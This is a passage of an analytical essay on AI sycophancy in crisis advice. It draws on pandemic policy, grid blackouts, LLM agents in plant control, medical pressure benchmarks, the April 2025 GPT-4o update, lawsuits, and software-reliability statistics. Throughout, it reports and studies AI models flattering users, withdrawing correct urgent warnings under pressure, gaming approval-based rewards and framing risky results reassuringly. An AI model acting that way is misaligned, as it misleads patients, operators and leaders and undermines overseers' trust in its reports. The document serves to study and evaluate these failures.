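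An AI assistant could introduce a similar bias into a briefing. Suppose a health minister who hopes to keep schools open asks for a summary of five forecasts, four of which project full hospitals within three weeks. A summary gamed for the minister's approval might begin with the fifth forecast and call the others worst cases. It might also report "no evidence of widespread transmission", which would be true if hardly anyone had taken a test. The bias will not always be towards reassurance. If a frightened public wants drastic action, a model trained on the public's ratings might exaggerate what closing the borders would achieve.

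The minister and the assistant are invented, and there is very little direct evidence of AI gaming approval when it gives outbreak advice. The closest real evidence is about people. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025) attributes the slow response in early 2020 partly to "misleading assurances" from the Department of Health and Social Care, and partly to a widespread belief that the country was well prepared. These findings show that false reassurance can delay a government's response, but the inquiry's summary does not trace the assurances to a wish to please ministers.

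As with missile detectors, developers could train forecasting models on recorded outcomes, because hospitals report admissions within weeks. Policy advice is harder to check, since nobody learns what would have happened under the policy a government rejected.

### Costly errors that governments corrected

During COVID-19, governments revised their policies repeatedly. The UK introduced voluntary restrictions on 16 March 2020 and a mandatory lockdown on 23 March. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded that the lockdown came a week too late and that an earlier one would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England by 1 July. This estimate is lower than the one by Arnold and colleagues, perhaps because they modelled earlier voluntary restrictions as well as an earlier lockdown. Either figure is an enormous loss, but the country survived it, and the government corrected its policy within seven days.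 By then, all four UK governments had received clear advice to impose a lockdown, so they did eventually follow unwelcome advice.

Later decisions also saved many people, so the first few did not settle the pandemic's outcome. Atkeson and Kissler (2024) estimate that behaviour changes and vaccination together saved close to 800,000 American lives between February 2020 and February 2024.

Governments made these corrections without first having to fix whatever had misled them. Hospitals filled up whether or not an adviser had predicted it, and British ministers could see that Italy had locked down on 9 March. A flattering AI assistant could not have hidden either fact for long, but it could still have delayed the response a week by describing the Italian outbreak as a special case or the first full hospitals as a local problem.

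How long officials can safely wait depends on what they do in the meantime. *Optimal timing of one-shot interventions for epidemic control* notes that it is sometimes best to hold a measure in reserve while scientists learn about a disease. But in a fast epidemic there is "effectively no time to learn" before the first decision, and waiting makes sense only once strong measures have suppressed transmission. A government that acts early and relaxes later has time to find out whether its advisers were wrong. Early measures also do harm, including lost schooling and income, and some of that harm can't be undone either.

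Some pandemic errors are probably irreversible. Suppose a new virus has infected 20 people in one town, cases double every 3.5 days, and health workers can trace the contacts of at most 100 cases. The workers can still contain the outbreak after one week, when there are 80 cases, but not after two, when there are 320. Reassuring advice that delays the response by a week is therefore harmful, but a two-week delay lets the virus escape, and no later policy can reverse that.

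The harm from an escape depends on how deadly the virus is. If the two-week delay causes 15,000 extra infections and the virus kills 0.5% of the people it infects, 75 of them will die. If it kills 30%, 4,500 will die. Neither figure includes deaths among people whom those 15,000 go on to infect. COVID-19 shows that a society can survive repeated errors with the less deadly kind of virus, but it is much weaker evidence that a society could survive them with the deadlier kind.

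### How a grid failure spreads

Electricity uses every available path from power stations to customers, so when one line fails, the power it carried moves immediately to the others. Suppose three identical lines carry 400 megawatts each, and none can safely carry more than 550. If one fails, the other two have to carry 600 each. If the overload then disconnects one of those, the last line has to carry all 1,200.

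Grid operators try to prevent this by keeping enough spare capacity to survive the loss of any one line or power station. If the three lines carried 350 MW each, the loss of one would leave 525 MW on each of the other two. The operators would then have to reduce the flow before a second line failed, which they can do only if they know that the first has failed.

Protective relays usually determine how fast a grid failure spreads. A relay measures the current, voltage or frequency at one place and opens a circuit breaker within a fraction of a second if the reading looks dangerous. This protects expensive equipment, such as large transformers that can take more than a year to replace. But a relay reacts to its own measurements, not the state of the whole grid, so disconnecting one line to protect it may overload the next. A very heavy load can also trip some relays meant to detect short circuits.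 Other relays disconnect customers automatically when demand exceeds supply and the grid's frequency falls.

The time available to operators can therefore range from hours to almost nothing, as three large failures illustrate.

On 14 August 2003, the alarm system failed in the control room of FirstEnergy, an Ohio electricity company. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), an investigation by the North American body responsible for grid reliability, found that operators received no new alarms after 14:14. They did not begin to suspect a fault for more than 90 minutes. An absence of new alarms normally meant nothing was wrong, so they had little reason to look for trouble.

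FirstEnergy lost three of its main transmission lines after 15:05, and the failures spread to smaller lines across northern Ohio. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004), another major line disconnected at 16:05:57. By 16:12 the north-eastern grid had broken into separate islands. The blackout affected an estimated 50 million people and cost the United States between $4 billion and $10 billion.

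Operators had about an hour between the first of these line failures and the final collapse. The Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout* reports that investigators concluded FirstEnergy could have prevented the blackout by disconnecting part of its system around Cleveland. The alarms were only one of the causes. BTW Media points out that the official chronology also includes failures of planning, maintenance and coordination, and that a tree caused the first line failure.

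In February 2021, Texas grid operators knew they were in trouble. Extreme cold had shut down power stations, and for more than two days an average of 34,000 MW of generating capacity was unavailable, according to *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages* (2021), a joint investigation by FERC, the federal energy regulator, and NERC. That was nearly half the highest winter demand the Texas grid had ever met. To prevent a collapse, the grid's operator ordered 20,000 MW of rolling blackouts. More than 4.5 million people lost power, some for four days, according to American City & County's *Federal report highlights Texas grid failures*. NBC 5 reports that the grid still came within minutes of an uncontrolled blackout.

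Spain and Portugal had even less time on 28 April 2025. Voltages had been fluctuating since 10:30, though within the normal range. Around midday, Spanish and French operators stopped oscillations, in which power swings back and forth across the grid, but their measures raised the voltage. *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, reports that generators supplying 355 MW disconnected in Granada at 12:32:57. Generators had been helping to hold the voltage down, so each disconnection pushed it higher and caused more. By 12:33:21, 24 seconds later, Spain had lost its ordinary power lines to France and Morocco.

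The Spanish operator still had unused shunt reactors, which lower voltage, but staff had to connect them by hand and did not have time. Automatic systems disconnected customers, but these systems are designed for power shortages and could not stop a failure caused by excessive voltage. ENTSO-E calls the event the first of its kind in Europe, so operators had no earlier case to learn from.

| Event | Warning | Uncontrolled collapse | Restoration |
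|---|---|---|---|
| North America, 2003 | About an hour after the first major line failed | About 6 minutes | Up to 4 days in parts of the United States |
| Texas, 2021 | Operators knew of the shortage | Avoided, by minutes | Up to 4 days for some customers |
| Spain and Portugal, 2025 | Voltage swings for 2 hours, within normal limits | 24 seconds | Nearly all Spanish demand by the next morning |

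### Restarting after a total shutdown

A power station needs electricity for its pumps, fans and controls before it can produce any. After a total shutdown, engineers therefore need either a neighbouring grid that still works or a black-start unit, a power station that can start without power from the grid. Hydroelectric stations often can, and others use diesel generators or batteries. Engineers then send power along a line to the next station, start it, and reconnect customers in small groups so that supply and demand stay in balance. Finally, they join the restored areas.

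*Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (Gouverneur, 2025) describes both methods of restoring power. Spain began with power from France and Morocco and later added black-start units, which can start without outside power. Portugal began with two black-start power stations and later received help from Spain. Red Eléctrica, the Spanish grid operator, had power at its first substation ten minutes after the collapse, thanks to the French connection, and had restored 99.95% of demand by 7:00 the next morning (Red Eléctrica, 2025).

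Recovery was possible because most of the equipment still worked. Relays had helped to spread the blackout, but they also helped to keep it short by disconnecting lines and generators before they could suffer serious damage. The grid can recover from most blackouts in this way, but people who depend on heating or medical equipment can die before the power returns. Texas officials attributed more than 200 deaths to the 2021 storm.

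A grid that could not restart would be much worse. According to Mondaq's *FERC and NERC issue critical report on February 2021 freeze*, investigators called for research after the Texas storm into whether the state's black-start units would be available in such cold, and for a study of additional links to neighbouring grids, which Texas largely lacks. The weather that stopped the ordinary power stations might also have stopped the black-start units needed to restart them. A wrong decision in those few minutes could then have left millions of people without power in freezing weather for much longer than four days.

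### Unwelcome advice in a control room

In both Ohio and Texas, the right advice was to deliberately cut off power to some customers. Such advice is very unpopular because it angers customers, the company has to explain itself, and if the cuts work, there is no collapse to justify them. An assistant trained on operators' ratings or public complaints might learn to suggest waiting for another measurement. Waiting is usually harmless because most disturbances pass, but in Ohio, FirstEnergy waited through the hour in which it could have contained the problem.

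More simply, training on approval could teach software to hide important alarms. Suppose a company trains its alarm-ranking software on operators' feedback. If 99 of every 100 alarms of a certain type are harmless, operators will mark them as a nuisance and the software will learn to hide them all, including the hundredth, which may be the first sign of a cascade. Operators would probably like having fewer alarms, and they can't give the software a low rating for hiding one they don't know about. The resulting silence would look much like the one in Ohio, although a computer fault unrelated to approval caused the Ohio alarms to fail.

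The Texas operators did order the blackouts, which suggests that trained people can take very unpopular measures when the danger is plain. Approval gaming would be more dangerous when the threat is still uncertain. Once a cascade is under way, as in the 24 seconds in Spain, any advice comes too late.

### Language models in grid and plant control

Researchers have begun to test language models for this work, mainly on simulated systems. In *PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026), an agent (a language model that can use software tools) receives a description of a power grid and can run a limited number of simulations. It has to find the equipment failures that would do the most damage and propose ways to limit their effects. A hidden program then recalculates whether the proposals would work physically, so a persuasive report earns no credit if the physics is wrong. Mylonas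 and colleagues found that agents differed in how many dangerous failures they found, how well they used their simulations and how well they supported their conclusions. A test that scored only the final answer would have missed much of this difference.

*GridMind* (2025) also uses conventional software for the physics. In one of its tasks, the language model turns a request into a calculation of how much each power station should produce, and an established program solves it. Solution quality was very consistent across language models, and smaller models could match larger ones while responding faster. Because the program does the calculation, a model has little opportunity to alter the numbers to please people. It could still choose a calculation likely to give a welcome answer, or describe a risky result in reassuring terms.

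Chemical plant operators face a similar problem after a fault, when they have to bring the plant to a safe state without shutting it down unnecessarily. In *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents*, Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026) let a language model propose the recovery steps but require separate software to check each one before the plant carries it out. They also list delay as a limit on such systems, since a good plan is useless if it arrives after the plant has shut itself down. *From Detection to Action* (2026) likewise examines whether agents can find effective corrections quickly enough.

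*Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (2026) describes such a check. A language model chooses targets for a simulated distillation process, which separates liquids by boiling them, and ordinary controllers carry out the targets. The system tests each new target on a copy of the simulated plant before accepting it. The researchers had also planned a safety component that would learn from data, but they left it out because they couldn't specify it well enough. Fixed rules alone therefore decide whether a change is safe, so the model can't influence the decision with a confident explanation.

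Some proposed checks can themselves be swayed by persuasion. *OperAItor* (2026) examines how to decide whether a plant should carry out an action that a language model suggests, since an action can be technically possible but wrong for the plant's current condition. One option it discusses is to have another language model judge the suggestion, which avoids the need for a simulator. If developers then trained the first model on the judge's decisions, they would be rewarding it for whatever the judge accepts, as in RLHF.

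Nuclear power stations demand more caution. *NuHF Claw* (2026) warns that most existing agent systems are designed to complete tasks rather than limit risk, and it rejects simply replacing operators. It proposes software that helps operators follow procedures and simulates their state of mind to predict confusion or overload before they make a mistake. A sycophantic assistant would be a different hazard, because it could mislead an operator who is calm and attentive.

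These projects examine planning, tool use and safety checks, and none of them experiments with training a model on operators' approval. Direct evidence of approval gaming in infrastructure control is therefore as limited as it is for pandemics. Infrastructure systems may still inherit the risk from the general-purpose models they are built on. *GridMind*, for example, used versions of GPT-5 and Claude, and the habits that Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured in ordinary conversations could carry over from such models.

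Researchers could look for those habits by giving an agent readings that suggest a power line is failing while a simulated operator insists that the sensor is broken. They could then count how often the agent drops the warning without running the simulation that would show whether the line is failing. They could check the agent's answer against the physics of the grid the same day, which they couldn't do with advice to a president or a health minister.

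## Advice during medical, personal and political crises

Someone with chest pain, or a parent whose child has a high fever, may have only minutes or hours to decide whether to go to hospital, and many people now ask a chatbot first. A wrong answer may harm only one person, whereas a blackout affects many, but the harm to that person can be irreversible.

### Whose catastrophe it is

Suppose a woman who is 32 weeks pregnant tells a chatbot that her baby has hardly moved all day, and adds that babies sleep a lot. The chatbot agrees, she stays at home, and the baby dies, which no later repair can undo.

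It is fairer to compare a chatbot with whatever people would have used instead than to count any irreversible loss to one person as a catastrophe. Under the stricter standard, a single death would defeat the correctability objection, but the same standard would condemn doctors and telephone helplines, which also sometimes make fatal mistakes. If a chatbot wrongly reassures ten people who would otherwise have gone to hospital, but persuades 50 equally sick people to go who would have stayed at home, it probably saves lives overall. This does not excuse the ten errors, since a better chatbot might have avoided them.

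If catastrophe instead means a loss to society as a whole, the objection would fail only if a great many errors did harm before anyone could fix the fault, or if the person asking for advice had power over many others.

### Patients who demand unneeded treatment

Most research on pressure from patients uses simulated conversations. In *SycoEval-EM* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), one language model played an emergency doctor and another played a patient who kept demanding opioids for back pain, antibiotics for viral sinusitis or a CT scan for a migraine-like headache. Medical guidelines advise against all three. The doctor's prompt included the guidelines and an instruction to show empathy. Over ten exchanges, the patient used one of five tactics, such as expressing fear or citing a supposed medical study.

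Peng and colleagues tested 19 models as the doctor in 75 conversations each. Mistral Medium 3.1 gave in and agreed to the treatment every time, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok-3 Mini never did. The choice of tactic hardly mattered. Newer models were not reliably firmer. GPT-5 Mini gave in 47% of the time, compared with 9% for the older GPT-4.1 Nano.

The two models that never gave in are good evidence that developers can build a model that withstands this kind of pressure. Those two might still give in occasionally, because a model that does so as often as 4.9% of the time could plausibly get through 75 conversations without giving in. Peng and colleagues ran their tests in October 2025, and developers have since replaced many of the models.

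All three requests were for too much care. An unnecessary scan costs money and exposes the patient to some radiation, but it rarely kills anyone, so these results are weak evidence of how models would respond to a patient who wants to ignore a heart attack. The models gave in least often on opioids (27%) and most often on scans (44%), and Peng and colleagues suggest that this is because the dangers of opioids are vivid and widely discussed. Models may therefore resist better when the danger is obvious, although severity made little difference in the everyday conversations that Bhattacharjee and colleagues studied. GPT-5 never agreed to opioids or antibiotics but agreed to the scan in 52% of conversations, so a developer who tested only the drugs would have missed the problem with scans.

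### Patients who want to stay at home

Pressure for too little medical care is more dangerous than pressure for too much. *MedPRESS* (Joy and Farhan, 2026) contains 600 conversations in which a user presses a model to accept an unsafe medical belief, and a physician reviewed the safe answer to each. In a third of them, the user has symptoms that need a doctor's attention and resists seeking care. The user first asks a question, then appeals to personal experience, to friends and to something read online, and finally demands agreement.

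Across 20 models, the rate of agreement with unsafe beliefs rose from 5.9% after the first message to 58.5% after the second and 75.7% after the last. The models did worst on symptoms that needed a doctor. The most resistant model, GPT-5.4 Mini, still agreed with an unsafe belief at some point in half of its conversations. Telling the models not to be sycophantic reduced unsafe agreement from about 58% to 44% of answers.

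The models nearly always avoided unsafe agreement at first, so ignorance cannot explain most of these failures. But the rates may not apply to the best commercial chatbots, since most of the 20 models were open-weight, meaning anyone can download them, and several were small. The user's messages also followed a script, so the user kept pushing even if the model had just given a good explanation.

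*SIM-UT* (Mittal, Mundhra and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness in health chatbots that organisations already run on WhatsApp in India, South Africa and Kenya. The researchers created simulated users with local experts who knew how real users communicate. The chatbots usually recognised an emergency at first, but withdrew the warning when the user played down the symptoms without adding any medical information. The pregnant woman's question comes from this study, and the Kenyan chatbot told her that a couple of small movements could be normal. The South African chatbot agreed that a mother could wait until morning after her child, who had an ear infection, developed a bad headache and sensitivity to light, which can be signs of meningitis.

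The Kenyan chatbot initially maintained its warning in only two of nine such scenarios, but after repeated changes it did so in all nine. Part of the problem was the software around the language model, which could close a conversation when the user wrote "thanks", even if an emergency was unresolved. Repairs to the South African chatbot were less complete. It refused seven times to say that waiting until morning was safe, but it never recommended anything more urgent than going to a clinic or pharmacy soon. Two of the researchers work for the company behind the testing tool, and the others for organisations that run or host the chatbots, so an independent test would be valuable.

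Mittal and colleagues also explain why user ratings would not have revealed the problem. A frightened patient who hopes to avoid hospital will find the reassuring answer helpful and may rate it highly, and the service's operators may never learn that the patient got worse. The correctability objection assumes that somebody will notice the error, but here the only person who sees the answer may be pleased with it.

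### Relatives who play down the symptoms

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for medical questions, in January 2026. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested its triage, or how well it judged urgency. They wrote 60 cases, each in 16 versions. In half of the versions, family or friends had played down the symptoms.

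In borderline cases, where doctors would accept either of two levels of urgency, the relatives' reassurance raised the share of altered recommendations from 3.3% to 13.3%. Nearly all the altered recommendations were still medically acceptable. The supplement to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* reports no harmful effect in cases that clearly needed prompt care. The chatbot underestimated the urgency of these cases in 17.9% of responses without the reassurance and 13.4% with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

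So the most direct test of relatives' reassurance gives no evidence that such reassurance makes this chatbot miss clear emergencies. This does not contradict the results of Mittal and colleagues, because each case in the test was a single message and nobody argued with the chatbot after its warning. A model may correctly discount a relative's opinion in the first message and still give in when the patient repeats it three times.

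The study became better known for finding that, in 33 of 64 responses to emergencies, ChatGPT Health advised seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours instead of going to the emergency department at once. All 33 came from two scenarios, a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). It made no such error in 128 responses about more typical emergencies, such as stroke and meningitis.

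OpenAI replied that the study did not reflect how people typically use the product, according to Pulse, a British news site for doctors. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of objection on six other models. Ramaswamy and colleagues had required the chatbot to choose one of four letters and had forbidden it to ask questions. In that format, the six models underestimated the urgency of the same emergencies in 17% of responses. When the models answered in ordinary prose, the figure rose to 50%, but in every prose answer counted as an error, the model had told the patient to see a doctor the same day. The error rate therefore depends heavily on how researchers classify an answer that falls between two categories.

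Recent models still make errors in medical and mental health crises. Most are probably ordinary mistakes, since nobody was pressing the models for reassurance. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, ChatGPT-5.5 underestimated the urgency of high-risk breathing problems in 8% of responses, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 16% and Grok 4.1 in 22%. In *Large language models for late-life depression*, ChatGPT's responses to older people in a mental health crisis were rated complete in 12 of 30 cases, and those of Doubao, a Chinese model, in 4 of 30. Better medical training might reduce these errors, but it would not necessarily stop a model from withdrawing a correct warning to please the user.

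### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case of approval gaming in a widely used product began on 24 April 2025, when OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model. OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. It also reinforced negative emotions, which could be dangerous for somebody in a personal crisis.

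OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial in separate tests. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. The company initially assessed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The model performed well on OpenAI's routine tests, and a small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's launch checks did not include a test for sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval than to the testers' concerns and released the model. The user trial was very unlikely to reveal the problem, because it measured much the same approval that the new reward had encouraged.

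The company completed the release on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days, with a partial repair after three.

People who trust that such errors can be corrected can fairly cite this case. The model did not resist the repair, and OpenAI published an account of its mistakes and promised to test for sycophancy before future releases. But the company's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* mentions that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, and neither account estimates how many of them acted on bad advice.

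Quick correction can prevent nearly all of the harm from a faulty update and still come too late for some users. Suppose that one user in 100,000 faces an irreversible personal decision in a given week, which is 5,000 people a week, or about 3,600 in five days. Suppose also that the update raised the chance of gamed advice by 10 percentage points, and that such advice led to disaster 2% of the time, as in the earlier risk calculation. On these invented numbers, about seven people would have suffered an irreversible loss in the five days before the update was corrected, compared with about 520 if the fault had lasted a year.

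### One model advising many people at once

When millions of people take advice from the same model, the errors in that advice may no longer be independent. Suppose a million people face the same question and each asks a different human adviser. If every adviser has a separate 1% chance of being wrong, about 10,000 people will get a wrong answer, and the number will almost never exceed 10,500. Now suppose they all ask one model that gives everybody the same answer, with a 1% chance of being wrong. The average number of wrong answers is still 10,000, but there is a 99% chance that nobody gets a wrong answer and a 1% chance that all million people do.

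Real chatbots fall between these extremes, because their answers vary with the wording of the question and partly by chance. Still, the results of Peng and colleagues suggest that errors cluster strongly by model. After they had adjusted for the patient's tactic and the treatment requested, differences between models accounted for about 64% of the remaining variation in whether the doctor gave in. People who use the same weak model therefore tend to get the same errors, and asking that model again through another company's app is a poor second opinion.

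Clustering does not always make matters worse. If a model misleads a million people about a million unrelated problems, the total harm is the sum of the individual harms. A fault that affects so many people is also easier to notice, which probably helped OpenAI recognise the GPT-4o problem within a weekend.

Many small errors can become a single large one when people's decisions affect each other. Suppose a bank with 200,000 equal depositors can pay out 10% of its deposits in a day. A false rumour spreads that the bank is failing, and worried customers tell a chatbot that they should withdraw their money. One customer who does so harms nobody. But if the chatbot agrees with 40,000 of them that morning and they all withdraw, the bank does fail, and customers who never asked for advice also lose access to their money.

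Any one of those 40,000 answers might look like harmless support for a cautious customer, so a reviewer who read them separately might see no serious error. Correction also offers little protection, because the bank could fail before the developer finished investigating. This example is invented, but it shows that a low limit on the harm from one answer is not enough if thousands of people receive the same answer before the developer corrects it.

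### Lawsuits over users in acute distress

Several families have sued over the deaths of people who had used ChatGPT. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who died by suicide, sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), their claims are wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability, under which a company can be responsible for a defective product even if it was not careless.

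The suit accuses ChatGPT of coaching the teenager to kill himself. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that OpenAI denies the chatbot caused his death. The company says that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he told it he had had suicidal thoughts for years before using it. The number of warnings alone cannot settle the dispute, because the rest of the conversations matter too.

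In January 2026, a San Francisco judge ordered this case coordinated with similar ones in California and paused them until a trial judge could take over. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counts 13 cases, and MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) counts 12. In April, a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a separate suit alleging that ChatGPT played a role in a man's killing of his mother and himself, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). The ruling did not decide whether the allegations are true.

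Two other suits resemble the medical tests more closely. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medicine that kept her alive. In Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*, a man alleges that the chatbot's advice led him to delay treatment until he had a massive blood clot in his lungs. Even if a court accepted both accounts, they would not show that a tendency to please users caused the advice, because the chatbot could have given the same advice through lack of medical knowledge.

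More plaintiffs sued OpenAI in October 2026. Eight state attorneys general filed separate but coordinated suits, and many of their claims repeat earlier accusations against Meta (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents some of the plaintiffs, announced three more suits, including one over the death of a 15-year-old.

On 1 December 2026, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reported that the families were still waiting to learn whether OpenAI could be held legally responsible. OpenAI has acknowledged that its April 2025 update was sycophantic and could raise mental health concerns, but nobody has established in court that sycophancy caused any of these deaths.

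Litigation is a slow way to correct errors. More than 15 months after the Raine family filed suit, liability remained undecided. Public pressure can work faster. On the day of the filing, OpenAI published a list of safeguards it hoped to improve, including easier access to emergency services, though any improvement came too late for the families who had already lost someone.

### Leaders who ask for advice in a crisis

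Advice to a political leader can affect a whole country, even though the leader's question may look much like a patient's. The closest experiments concern managers. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu, 2026) tested four leading models on 30 business decisions and on flawed instructions from a manager. Some models challenged the faulty assumptions, while others tended to comply. The advice improved at every level of management when people first clarified ambiguities in the request.

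These were business problems, not emergencies, and a manager's mistake is usually easier to reverse than a government's. There are few direct experiments on advice to governments, so any conclusion about heads of state must be partly inferred from these studies and from what is known about human advisers.

Suppose a president announces on television that a large protest is the start of a coup, and then asks whether to send in the army. Every adviser now knows the answer the president expects. In Prendergast's model of yes-men, an adviser in this situation no longer gains by reporting honestly. An adviser who disagrees may also look disloyal during a crisis. If the soldiers shoot, nobody will learn whether the crowd would have gone home peacefully, so the adviser who recommended force may escape blame.

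Human advisers may still speak up, because they could face an inquiry later or have children in the crowd. A language model's incentives do not change during the crisis, because its training is already over. But a president who has taken a public position will probably ask questions in a way that leaves little room for doubt. In tests by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, models agreed inappropriately about 2.4 times as often with users who seemed to have made up their minds as with those who invited criticism.

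The president will also have less opportunity to check the answer. Normally, lawyers, officials and political rivals might spend days examining a proposal, and any of them could find the flaw. In a crisis, a handful of people may decide within an hour, and they may even ask the model to check its own advice. The human review that Ozturk Birim and colleagues recommend is easy to skip in these conditions.

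Small changes at each stage can multiply. The earlier calculation gave a 1 in 500 chance of catastrophe for each critical case. Suppose the president's certainty makes gamed advice 2.4 times as likely, as in those tests, and haste doubles both the chance that someone acts on it and the chance that nothing else prevents the harm. The risk rises almost tenfold, to about 1 in 50.

Leaders have protections that most patients lack. A president can call the police commander, compare intelligence reports and ask an opponent of the plan to argue against it, while a patient alone at night may have only the chatbot. But both can make a fatal mistake before anyone identifies the faulty advice, and the president's can affect hundreds of families instead of one.

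## What tests and near misses can show before the first disaster

Correction can work even when a single error would be catastrophic, because developers don't have to wait for someone to act on a gamed answer. They can put the same question to the model in a rehearsal, where a wrong answer harms nobody. If a rehearsal or a near miss in real use exposes the fault, developers can repair it before the first disaster. This works only if there are enough rehearsals and somebody recognises the wrong answers.

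### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose a model has a fixed chance p of giving a disastrous answer each time someone asks a certain kind of question. Its chance of getting through n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance is small when p is large, so a clean record is evidence that p is small. By convention, statisticians rule out values of p that would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time. The largest remaining value solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, this 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n.

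A thousand trials without a failure put the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate at 0.3%. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million clean trials. A 99% chance of surviving 1,000 critical decisions requires a risk of about 1 in 100,000 per decision, which would take about 300,000 clean trials to establish. A single failure in n trials raises the limit from about 3/n to about 4.7/n.

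*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) cites a test in which a version of OpenAI's o4-mini showed no sign of one kind of misbehaviour in 2,800 runs. The upper limit on the true rate is about 1 in 930, but this is not an estimate, because the test can't distinguish that rate from zero.

The rule also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. ChatGPT Health never underestimated the urgency of typical emergencies such as stroke in 128 responses, so the rule would give a limit of about 2.3%. But many of those responses were to versions of the same few cases, so they provide less evidence than responses to 128 unrelated cases.

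### Why engineers gave up on testing alone

Engineers faced this problem with aircraft software long before chatbots. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered software that may have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A program at that limit would fail on average once in about ten billion hours, so observing one failure would take more than a million years when testing one copy, or 114 years when testing 10,000 copies.

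Engineers could try to save time by measuring how fast a program improves as they remove its bugs, then extending the trend. Butler and Finelli did this with a program whose failure rate per input had fallen from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. The trend implied that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the standard, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

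Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why reliability improves more slowly as testing continues. Faults that cause frequent failures show up early, so the remaining faults cause failures only rarely, and fixing each one improves reliability less. In one command and control system, increasing the total testing time nearly twelvefold raised the average time between failures less than fourfold. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and only another long run without failures can show that it did not. This is a serious difficulty for language models because retraining can change a model's answers on subjects the developers never meant to touch.

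They also calculate that, for someone with no prior opinion of a program, t hours without a failure imply an even chance of another t hours without one. By the same reasoning, 1,000 clean rehearsals give an even chance that the next 1,000 real decisions will all go well, and about a 99.6% chance that the next four will. If those four decisions concern nuclear warnings, a 1 in 250 chance of at least one disastrous answer is far too high.

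Other evidence can help, though Littlewood and Strigini doubt that it can close the gap:

- A good record with similar products gives some confidence. But if ten products made by the same method have all met the standard, somebody who started with no opinion should still see a 1 in 12 chance that the next one won't.
- Mathematical proof can establish that a program matches its formal description. The description may still be wrong about the world, and people also make mistakes in proofs.
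- A series of small changes to a trusted design, each followed by long use, can build up a convincing record if the parts interact in simple ways.
- Several teams can write separate versions of a program and let them vote. This helps, but less than one might expect, because difficult inputs tend to defeat several versions at once.

According to Butler and Finelli's figures for the voting scheme, if each of three versions fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two or more fail together about three times in a trillion runs. But when Knight and Leveson tested 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

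Littlewood and Strigini suggest avoiding the need for such reliable software. They cite British guidelines under which nuclear engineers were never to assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. Showing even that rate takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, an international safety standard, highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical systems but recognises that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

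Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for programs that rarely receive input. If a program receives one input a month and engineers can test each input in a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing could be enough to meet the same one-in-a-billion standard. A president may face very few nuclear warnings in a term, but developers can test a model on millions of invented ones beforehand. It is therefore much easier to run enough trials for an AI adviser than for an autopilot.

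In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), a look back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini observed that fast computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. Engineers now had more reason to doubt the simulation itself and the "test oracle", which decides whether each output is correct. The oracle for an autopilot might be a calculation of where the aircraft should be, but for advice to a president it would probably be a person. If an expert needed ten minutes for each answer, three million answers would take about 250 working years, so developers would be tempted to use quicker graders or another AI model.

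### Forecasting rare behaviour from smaller samples

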